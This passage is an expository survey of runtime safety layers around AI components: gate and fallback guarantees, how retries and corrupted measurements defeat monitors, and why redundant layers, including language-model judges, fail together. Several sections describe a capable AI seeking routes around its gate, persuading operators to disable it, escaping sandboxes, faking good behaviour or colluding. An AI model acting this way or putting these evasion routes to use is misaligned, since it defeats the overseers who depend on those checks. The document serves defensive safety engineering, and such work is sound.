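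A monitor can insert an action only if it has the means to carry it out. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor may be too slow, or may lack a password that the action needs. For instance, a gateway that has to reverse a payment needs its own authority to do so. Even a monitor with these powers cannot enforce "leak no information" exactly, because it observes only one run.

### A guarantee that survives a change of component

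Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, set out general conditions under which developers can replace the inner component without repeating the safety argument, as they can with Simplex. Their paper, a preprint from September 2026, is an unreviewed draft, although its central proofs are short enough to check by hand. It describes a gate that permits a set of actions at each step and engages a fallback if the inner component proposes anything else. The guarantee rests on three conditions:

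- **No bypass.** The component has no way to act except through the gate, and nothing it tells the gate can make an unsafe action permissible.
- **A permitted set that is sound as a whole.** The gate controls the chance that the set contains any unsafe action at all. Controlling the chance of error for each action separately is not enough.
- **A certified fallback.** Engineers have shown in advance that the fallback keeps the system safe whenever it takes over, provided that the gate has worked correctly up to then.

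Let $\alpha_t$ be the largest chance that the permitted set contains an unsafe action at step $t$, and let $\eta$ be the chance that the engineers' advance proof does not hold in practice. Over $T$ steps,

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta.$$

Suppose a robot arm makes 1,000 decisions in a shift, with $\alpha_t$ at one in a million and $\eta$ at one in 10,000. The chance of a violation is at most $0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011$, or about one shift in 900. The formula includes nothing about the inner component, so this bound would be the same if someone replaced the arm's controller halfway through the shift with one that knew everything about the arm and was trying to cause an accident. A bad controller would trigger the fallback more often and get less work done.

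The risk in this example grows with the number of decisions. Wan and colleagues show how to avoid this with a gate that first works out a range of states the system might be in, then uses an exact calculation to permit only actions that are safe in all of them. If there is a 99.9% probability that the range contains the true state throughout the shift, the total risk is at most 0.1% plus $\eta$, however many decisions the arm makes. Engineers have to calculate the range for all measurements together. If 13 independent measurements each have their own 95% range, the chance that all 13 ranges are right is only $0.95^{13}$, or 51%.

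The gate can use information from the inner component as long as that information only shrinks the permitted set. The gate may refuse more when an agent reports that it is unsure. But if the gate skipped its check whenever the agent reported high confidence, the agent could bypass the check by always reporting high confidence.

Simplex is a special case of this result, with one proposal per step and perfect information about the state. Wan and colleagues leave open how to calculate which actions are safe and how to certify the fallback. The disputes over world models concern these two questions.

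### Why testing proposals one at a time fails

Many systems check each proposal as it arrives and let the inner component try again after a refusal. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts an unsafe proposal 5% of the time. A warehouse robot is in a position where every route is unsafe, and its planner keeps offering new ones. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of $n$ unsafe routes is

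$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n,$$

which is 40% for ten routes and 92% for fifty. The planner doesn't need to be hostile. It only has to keep trying, and language-model agents routinely do that.

The checker's errors may not be independent. Retrying adds no risk if the checker makes the same mistake about every route, but ten routes carry a 50% risk if its errors never coincide. An error rate for single proposals therefore gives no reliable limit on the risk once the component can retry.

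The remedy is to control the error for the whole set. To keep the chance of permitting any unsafe route among ten below 5%, the gate could test each at an error rate of 0.5%. The planner could then try all ten in any order without raising the risk above 5%. Wan and colleagues also prove that controlling the error for the whole set is necessary if the limit has to hold for every possible component, because a component with full information would pick an unsafe action whenever the gate permitted one. A system that doesn't meet this condition can still be safe, for example because its planner is good, but its safety then depends on the planner.

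Repeated attempts don't weaken exact rules. A refund gateway that compares the amount with the purchase price can refuse 1,000 excessive requests as reliably as one. The reinforcement-learning shield that accepted three ranked choices was also unaffected, since it calculated the safe actions exactly. Language-model judges are much more vulnerable to repeated attempts. He and Yu's single judge approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, and if its errors were independent, an agent with five attempts would get at least one unsafe change approved 64% of the time.

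### The cost of poor measurements

A gate that cannot tell a safe situation from a dangerous one has to refuse in both or accept in both. Wan and colleagues turn this observation into a limit on every possible gate. Suppose a delivery robot wants to drive through a plastic curtain in a warehouse. The action is safe if the aisle behind the curtain is empty and unsafe if someone is standing there. Then

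$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1,$$

where:

- $\alpha$ is the allowed chance that the gate permits an unsafe action when someone is there
- $\beta$ is the allowed chance that the gate refuses to let the robot through when the aisle is empty
- $\delta$ measures how well the gate's information separates the two situations. It is the largest difference that any reading, or group of readings, can show between its probability in one situation and its probability in the other, so 0 means that they look identical and 1 means that the gate can always tell them apart.

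When the aisle is empty, the gate lets the robot through with probability at least $1 - \beta$. Putting a person behind the curtain changes that probability by at most $\delta$, so the gate still lets the robot through with probability at least $1 - \beta - \delta$. This lower bound cannot exceed $\alpha$, and rearranging gives the result.

With $\delta = 0.1$ and the risk held to $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta$ must be at least 0.89. For example, a sensor might read "clear" 11% of the time when the aisle is empty and 1% of the time when someone is there. A gate that lets the robot through only on "clear" meets the risk limit, but refuses 89% of the time when the aisle is empty. No other rule based on the same readings can refuse less often and still meet the limit. A sensor with $\delta = 0.9$ could lower the refusal rate to 9%. Repeated readings can also raise $\delta$, but only if the sensors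 respond at least slightly differently to the two situations.

The gate lacks the information to determine whether anyone is behind the curtain, but the robot can still operate safely if the warehouse fences off the aisle to keep people out, or if the robot moves through slowly enough not to hurt anyone. If neither option exists, the robot has to use its fallback.

Wan and colleagues' result covers only one gate, which limits its use for nested safety layers. Suppose one gate controls a robot's wheels and another controls its arm. The first permits driving if the arm is folded, and the second permits reaching if the robot is stationary. Each gate's decision depends on what the other is about to allow, which may depend on readings that only the other receives. Wan and colleagues state that the risk would have to be recalculated for several gates on separate channels, so their theorem does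 not yet provide a guarantee for a system like this robot.

### When an attacker controls some of the measurements

An attacker can make a dangerous state look exactly like a safe one, which in effect reduces $\delta$ to zero. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a single-author preprint from October, works out how much redundancy protects against this. The paper studies a mobile-phone network in which a learned controller shares traffic between cells, the areas that base stations serve. A monitor hands control to a fallback if a cell comes close to overload. Many of the monitor's measurements come from phones, and an attacker can buy phones.

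Suppose the attacker controls $q$ measurement channels and the monitor has no information about which ones. If the measurements are noise-free, a monitor that intervenes only when the system has actually left its normal range can guarantee safety if and only if, after any $2q$ channels are removed, the rest still determine the system's state.

The hot-water tank shows where the factor of two comes from. If two level gauges read 40 and 95 litres, the monitor cannot tell which is faulty. If there are three gauges and only one is faulty, the two working gauges agree, so the monitor can reject the third reading. Three gauges meet the condition for $q = 1$ because removing any two leaves one.

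Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six cells with one phone-based channel per cell and two trusted counters inside the network. This system could withstand one corrupted channel. With two corrupted, a monitor that acted on a single estimate chosen by the attacker never switched to the fallback, and the load deviation exceeded 50 times the permitted limit. Another monitor checked every state consistent with the readings and switched if any was too close to the limit, which kept the deviation below 60% of the limit.

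The cautious monitor cannot miss a real overload as long as the true state is among those it considers. But an attacker can force it to use the fallback at will. The phone network then loses the benefits of the learned controller. On an aircraft, an attacker could trigger a 5-G pull-up.

Measurements that an attacker cannot influence help far more than additional vulnerable ones. With a third trusted counter, the counters alone could determine the state, so the monitor could tolerate corruption in all six phone channels. The monitor also needs only the information relevant to the rule. When the rule concerned the network's total load rather than each cell's load, the original system could withstand three corrupted channels instead of one. These numbers come from a simplified simulation of one small network, and other networks gained either more or nothing.

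Digital signatures do not solve the problem, because they establish who sent a measurement, not whether it is true. The result also applies to monitoring AI agents. Al-Eryani shows that a monitor which relies only on agents' messages cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel, because it has no information independent of the agents. An outer layer for an agent should therefore get its facts from another source, as the refund gateway does by taking prices from the shop's records.

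### Harm that shows too late

Even accurate measurements may reveal harm only after it is too late to prevent it. This can happen with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure, and researchers have trained programs to recommend the doses.

Suppose an outer layer caps each dose and raises an alarm if the patient's blood pressure leaves a set range. Two patients each receive a litre of fluid, and both have normal blood pressure for the next few hours. One recovers, but the other's heart cannot cope with the extra fluid, which slowly builds up in the lungs. By the time a measurement crosses a limit, stopping the drip may no longer prevent serious harm, because the patient left the recoverable states while every reading still looked normal.

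A lower cap would protect the second patient but could deprive the first of fluid he needs. Unlike stopping a lift, withholding treatment is not a safe fallback. The cap is still useful against gross errors, such as a dose ten times too large, because those are visible in the recommendation itself.

Imperial College London describes a study with the University of York that addressed this problem before deployment. The researchers tested AI systems that support clinical decisions. They used scenarios that experts had defined as relevant to safety and compared the systems' results with those of human clinicians. For systems trained by reinforcement learning, they also adjusted the reward, which is an intrinsic control, and improved performance within predefined safety constraints. The tests need no access to the component's internals, but they cover only the dangers that the experts thought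 of.

### Whether a regulator must model what it regulates

A well-known theorem seems to rule out any layer that has no information about the component inside it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that regulating a system well requires making a model of it. If an outer layer regulates a neural network, it would then have to contain a model of the network, and engineers would again have to study the network's internals.

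This objection misidentifies what the layer regulates. A lift's governor regulates the speed of the car, and the program that chooses the motor's speed is one of several things that can disturb that speed. The water-tank shield contains a model of the tank but not of the learning program, and Auto GCAS doesn't need a model of the pilot. In each case, the layer or its design includes a model of the inner component's surroundings and allows for any behaviour by the component itself.

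The theorem is also narrower than its title. Conant and Ashby's abstract limits it to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the original proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The paper proves a new version that covers every good regulator, but it uses a different definition of a model, under which the model may be trivial. A safety layer does not have to be maximally successful. The governor only has to keep the car below a certain speed, so it can treat all lower speeds alike.

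A layer that has no model of the inner component loses some performance. The diving aircraft needed about 15 m of extra height because its controller might issue the worst possible command between checks. Engineers could shrink this margin if they could prove that the controller never exceeds a certain dive rate. An extra 15 m hardly matters for an aircraft, but allowing for the worst possible message from an agent with access to a company's email might mean forbidding email altogether. A reliable model of the component's behavior would therefore be much more useful for the agent than for the aircraft.

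### When the component can look for a way round

The no-bypass condition is easiest to defend when the inner component is not trying to defeat it. A highly capable AI might try, and some people doubt that the condition could then hold. They argue that the guarantee requires engineers to close every route by which the component could affect the world, but engineers can close only the routes they have thought of. A sufficiently capable system could find others, so the guarantee would fail for the systems where it matters most.

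In early theoretical work, Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that a rule against sending works only if its definition of sending covers all of them. Ligatti and colleagues add that a monitor is useless if the program can reach a device directly or corrupt the monitor. For an ordinary program, finding these routes is a long but limited job for engineers. A capable AI could search for them too, and might be better at it than the engineers.

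Even a small chance of a bypass can account for most of the risk. Wan and colleagues note that if the component can act directly with probability $p$, the chance of a violation is at least $p$ multiplied by the rate at which the component would choose unsafe actions. That rate could be 100%, since the guarantee must hold for any component. With $p = 1\%$, the robot arm's risk would then be at least 1%, about nine times the limit of 0.0011 calculated earlier. Testers also can't easily show that $p$ is small for a system more capable than they are, because they could miss a bypass that exists.

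A component can also get around a layer through people, as with the AI in Conitzer's outer sandbox. A gate may check every message correctly and still pass one that persuades an operator to switch the gate off.

One reply is that a component cannot use a connection that does not exist, however intelligent it is. The lift's program could not close the governor's switch again unless something linked the two. Engineers can therefore start with no connections and add a few that they understand, instead of starting with an ordinary computer and trying to block every route out. The HACMS results suggest that this can work, although the attackers in those tests were human.

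A layer can also restrict what the AI can send out. An AI that may return only machine-checked proofs has little opportunity to persuade or deceive. This restriction makes the no-bypass condition far more believable, but it rules out most of what people want from a general-purpose assistant.

A third reply is to give up the absolute guarantee. If the chance of a bypass is 1% and training has reduced the rate of unsafe choices to 1%, the combined risk might be one in 10,000, and even an imperfect layer would be worth having. But multiplying the two figures assumes they are independent, which is doubtful because a component that works to find a bypass is more likely than most to misuse it. The safety argument would also depend on the component's dispositions again, and the outer layer was supposed to avoid that dependence.

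The agents' escapes from faulty isolation during tests in 2026 show that developers still do not reliably meet the no-bypass condition, but not that better isolation would also have failed. The argument for inevitable failure depends on how a much more capable system would fare against isolation built with the greatest care, and nobody has tested that.

The argument qualifies Wan and colleagues' result, because whether a bypass exists can depend on what a replacement component can do. A gate that reliably contained last year's model may still calculate the permitted actions correctly for this year's, but its developers would have to check again that the new model cannot bypass it.

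## Whether the layers fail independently

Since any single layer can fail, engineers often put several around the same component and multiply their failure rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the argument for attacks on AI systems. If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability $\prod_i m_i$. Two layers that each fail on one demand in 100 would then fail together on one in 10,000, and a third would bring that down to one in a million. (A demand is any occasion that calls for the layers to act, such as a dangerous command.)

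Two layers fail independently if knowing that one has failed on a demand does not change the chance that the other has. If their failures aren't independent, multiplying their failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail can give a result that is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### How a shared cause limits extra layers

The lift in the opening section uses one overspeed governor to trigger both its brake and its wedges, so a seized pulley could disable both.

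Suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables every layer at once. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, $\beta$. If each layer fails with probability $p = 0.01$, the shared cause strikes on one demand in 1,000, and each layer also fails by itself on nine in 1,000. The chance that both fail is about

$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.00108,$$

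or once in about 925 demands. That is nearly 11 times as often as independence predicts.

A third layer with the same shared cause adds almost no protection. The chance that all three fail is about $0.001 + 0.009^3$, or once in 999 demands. Reducing the shared cause would help far more. If separate power supplies and sensors cut $\beta$ to 1%, two layers would fail together about once in 5,000 demands. No number of layers could achieve that rate with $\beta$ at 10%.

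### Some demands are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together without sharing any part. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied programs that different people write separately to the same specification. They defined the difficulty $\theta(x)$ of each demand $x$ as the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on it.

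Pick two of these programs at random. On a given demand, each fails with probability $\theta(x)$, and because the authors worked separately, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all demands gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \text{Var}(\theta),$$

where $p$ is the average failure rate of one program. A variance is never negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two figures are equal only if every demand is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

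For example, suppose a tenth of demands defeat each layer 10% of the time and the rest never do. Each layer fails on 1% of demands overall. Both fail on

$$0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.001$$

of them, or one in 1,000. The formula gives the same answer, with 0.0001 from $p^2$ and 0.0009 from the variance. A third layer would reduce joint failures to one in 10,000, so it helps much more than it did with the shared cause, though still far less than independence promises.

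The outcome would be worse if the same 1% of demands always defeated every layer. Each layer would still fail once in 100 demands, but so would the whole stack, however many layers it had. Engineers who tested the layers one at a time would measure a 1% failure rate in both cases.

An attacker makes this problem worse by choosing which demands to send. In the first example, an attacker who sends only the hard tenth of demands gets past both layers once in 100 attempts instead of once in 1,000.

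Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting, using a spread of difficulty that they considered reasonable but had not measured. The average program failed on two demands in 10,000. The vote needed 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the programs failed independently. If more than half of the possible programs fail on some demand, adding voters makes a wrong result on that demand more likely. Layers that can each block an action avoid this problem, because adding a layer that can only block never lets more actions through.

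The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that a later theory by Littlewood and Miller allows well-chosen differences in method to do better. For two methods $A$ and $B$, the variance becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance between two layers' failures can be negative. Suppose a camera misses 2% of pedestrians at night and none by day, while a heat sensor misses none at night and 2% by day, when the road can be as warm as a person. If half of the pedestrians appear at night, each sensor misses 1% overall, but the two never miss the same pedestrian.

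### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested independence directly. Its co-author Nancy Leveson is the safety engineer who argues that safety is a property of whole systems.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

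Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about seven in 10,000. The paper's test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so the distance between the programmers did not prevent shared faults.

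Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of four in 100,000 for groups of three programs, about an eighteenth of the rate for a single program. Based on the individual failure rates, groups of three programs that failed independently would have had a rate of about one in a million.

The reply addresses criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of multi-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the students in the experiment had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the six-page specification left little room for different designs. Their own study of six programs had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

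Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They could find no evidence that the rival study had tested for independence. They also argued that its 64-page specification had fixed so much of the design that the programs were nearly the same. They wrote that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, had reached the same conclusion as theirs.

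This account comes from one side of the dispute, but its point about faults and failures is correct. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they studied. It remained unknown whether a stricter process would reduce joint failures, and they said nobody had run the controlled experiment needed to find out.

Cost used to discourage such experiments. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that $N$ independent programs cost about $N$ times as much as one, but that language models have made them much cheaper. Programs written by language models can still share mistakes, though. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that when Ron and colleagues had AI agents write the programs, voting among three versions cut the average number of failures only about threefold, from roughly 387 to 131.

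### When a chemical plant can count a safeguard

Chemical plants avoid some of this false confidence by restricting which safeguards engineers can include in the multiplication. In a method called layer of protection analysis, a safeguard counts as an independent protection layer only if it meets three conditions:

- **Effective.** It can prevent the accident by itself, and in time.
- **Independent.** It does not rely on anything that may have started the trouble, or on any other layer that the engineers have already counted.
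- **Auditable.** Staff can inspect and test it, and keep records to show that it works.

Engineers also usually expect a layer to cut the risk at least tenfold.

Suppose a controller fills a fuel tank, using a gauge to decide when to close the valve. Without other protection, it overfills the tank once in ten years. The tank also has an alarm that reads the same gauge, and a separate float switch that closes a second valve and fails once in 100 demands. If the gauge sticks, the controller keeps pumping and the alarm stays silent, so the engineers cannot count the alarm as an independent layer. They can count the float switch, which reduces the rate to one overflow in 1,000 years. If they also credited the alarm with a tenfold reduction, they would claim one in 10,000 years without any extra protection against a stuck gauge.

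Many AI safeguards would fail this test. For example, a guard that checks an agent's payment by reading the agent's own explanation would fail for the same reason as the alarm. Layers that pass may still not be fully independent, because the same technician may calibrate the gauge and maintain the float switch.

### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often different models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, two that both got a question wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

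Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that two models fail independently. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a link between the models.

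*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, across 130 models, that similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. Its measure of similarity is zero when two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not appear to explain the trend.

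These studies are about matching answers, but a guard that can only allow or block has just one way to miss an attack, so how often every model is wrong at once is more relevant. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted 2.3%.

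Measuring how often two layers fail together can miss failures that defeat every layer. Suppose three layers each fail on ten demands in 100, and each pair fails together on one. The pairwise figures are the same whether all three pairs fail on the same demand, which then defeats every layer, or on three different demands, each of which one layer still handles.

Chen's estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 3% to 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model. Still, the result is a good reason to measure all the layers together.

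Adding more models often brings little benefit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in numerical estimates and found an average correlation of $\rho = 0.591$ between different models. The number of independent estimates that would be worth as much as an average of $N$ correlated ones is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

so 30 models are worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

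Voting can be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it. Letting any member of a panel block an action would allow one correct model to stop a bad action, but it would also block good actions whenever a single member wrongly objected.

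These figures come from exam questions rather than attacks, so they cannot give the failure rate of a real set of guards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a closer test of seven defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The defences included text filters, a classifier and probes of the model's internal activity. All 15 measurable pairs of defences tended to fail together, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Grouping the attacks by difficulty removed much of this correlation, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model. The paper also reports correlated errors between model judges from different vendors when they checked agents' actions.

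### Guarding a model with the same model

A guard that runs the same model as the agent it checks is the clearest case of a shared weakness, because the guard is likely to misread whatever the agent misread. This setup is convenient, since the developer already has the model and can turn it into a reviewer with a new prompt.

Suppose hidden instructions fool the agent in 5% of emails. If a guard has the same failure rate but fails independently, the instructions get past both in 0.25% of emails. If the guard is a copy of the agent and is fooled by 60% of the emails that fooled the agent, the instructions get past both in 3% of emails, which is 12 times as many.

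Prompting copies of a model differently may not do much to stop them failing together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by 12 models for 224 problems. Programs from the same model failed together more often than programs from different models. Changing the programming language had a moderate effect, and changing the prompting strategy had almost none. Even with different models, voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent. If this also applies to judges, giving two copies of a model the roles of "security auditor" and "database administrator" will reduce their shared errors much less than using two different models.

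Judges are also too lenient towards models like themselves. Kim and colleagues found that a judge gives credit for wrong answers it would have given itself. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model got 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

A copy of the agent can still be a useful guard if it receives different information. If it reads only the proposed payment and the shop's own records, the instructions hidden in the customer's email cannot reach it unless the agent repeats them in the payment. But the copy would share the agent's other weaknesses, such as a tendency to misread dates.

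### Weaknesses that training methods share

The same problem affects developers who combine several methods of training a model to behave well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) checks seven such methods against seven conditions that might make them fail.

Three techniques that fit easily into current training have almost the same weaknesses. One rewards answers that people rate highly, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker one. Dung and Mai argue that all three could fail if a model learned early on to fake good behaviour, if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations, or if judging an answer was about as hard as producing it. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than if they failed independently.

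Two other techniques shared fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but would fail if the AIs colluded. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Collusion would not affect it, but a model that was already deceptive might fool it. The only weakness that Dung and Mai's table clearly lists for both is that training may carry over badly to new situations.

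These are judgements rather than measurements. The table marks each weakness only as present, absent or unclear, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from it. It also conflicts with the text in places. According to the text, iterated amplification, in which a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks both as absent. The general concern is still plausible, and Goel and colleagues mention a real example. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to training it to refuse, but later work found that the two had similar effects.

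Dung and Mai's comparison leaves out monitoring and other controls applied to a finished model. Some of those controls, such as the gateway that caps refunds, would still work if the model were faking good behaviour.

Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances. The earlier arithmetic supports this. If the second layer fails once in 100 demands but shares a tenth of its failures with the first, both layers fail together about once in 925 demands. If it fails once in 20 demands but independently of the first, both fail together once in 2,000.

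### What makes layers different, and what it costs

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component does not defeat them all. Engineers can separate layers in several ways, but whichever they use, the layers still share something.

| What differs | Shared failure it reduces | Main cost | What the layers may still share |
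|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One instrument is blocked or deceived | More equipment to calibrate, and a rule for when readings disagree | Conditions that affect both, such as heavy snow |
| Methods | One kind of reasoning breaks down | Expertise in two technologies | The specification |
| Hardware | A chip or power supply fails | Weight, power and money | A bug in software that runs on both |
| Authors | One person misunderstands the task | Close to double the development work | Education and common misconceptions |
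| Information | A false statement misleads both layers | A trusted record that someone has to maintain | Errors in that record |

Giving the layers different information is probably the most useful of these for language-model agents, because so many attacks on them work through text. This can be easy when a trusted record already exists, such as a shop's price list. But when the guard needs context that only the untrusted text contains, withholding that text forces it to block many good actions.

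The specification is the hardest thing to keep separate between layers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that even a large group of models judges its work against a specification that it did not write and cannot question. If the shop's rule mistakenly allows refunds on gift cards that customers have already spent, every layer that enforces the rule correctly will approve those refunds. It would help to have a second team write its own specification from the original hazards, but the teams would then have to settle every difference between their rules.

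Independence also increases the number of false alarms. If three layers each block 5% of good actions and their errors are independent, together they block

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%.$$

If the layers all made the same mistakes, they would block only 5%. Layers that make different mistakes can catch one another's misses, but they also make the system refuse more often, so people may switch one off.

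### Testing for independence

Engineers can test for independence by giving every layer the same demands and recording which layers fail on each. The test should include many hard demands, because layers may never fail on easy ones. Each layer has to run on every demand, even if another layer has already blocked it. Ordinary operating records often lack some of these results, since an action that the first layer blocks may never reach the second.

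Strong dependence is fairly easy to detect. If two layers each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 10,000 demands. The layers in the hard-demand example would fail together about ten times in 10,000, which is very unlikely to happen by chance if their failures are independent.

Showing that layers fail independently takes much more testing than showing that one layer is reliable. By the method used earlier for flight hours, about 300 demands without a failure show with 95% confidence that one layer fails less than once in 100 demands. To show that two layers fail together less than once in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 demands without a joint failure. Those tests establish the combined rate directly, so engineers no longer need to assume independence.

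Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high reliability, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace them. A claim of one failure in a billion hours therefore needs other support, such as a proof or a physical reason why no single event could disable both layers.

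Testing can also make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. If two teams debug with the same tests, both programs can keep the faults those tests miss.

The results also go out of date. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a developer updates a model. Two guards from different companies may fail on different attacks this year, then fail on the same ones after both companies train on the same new data.
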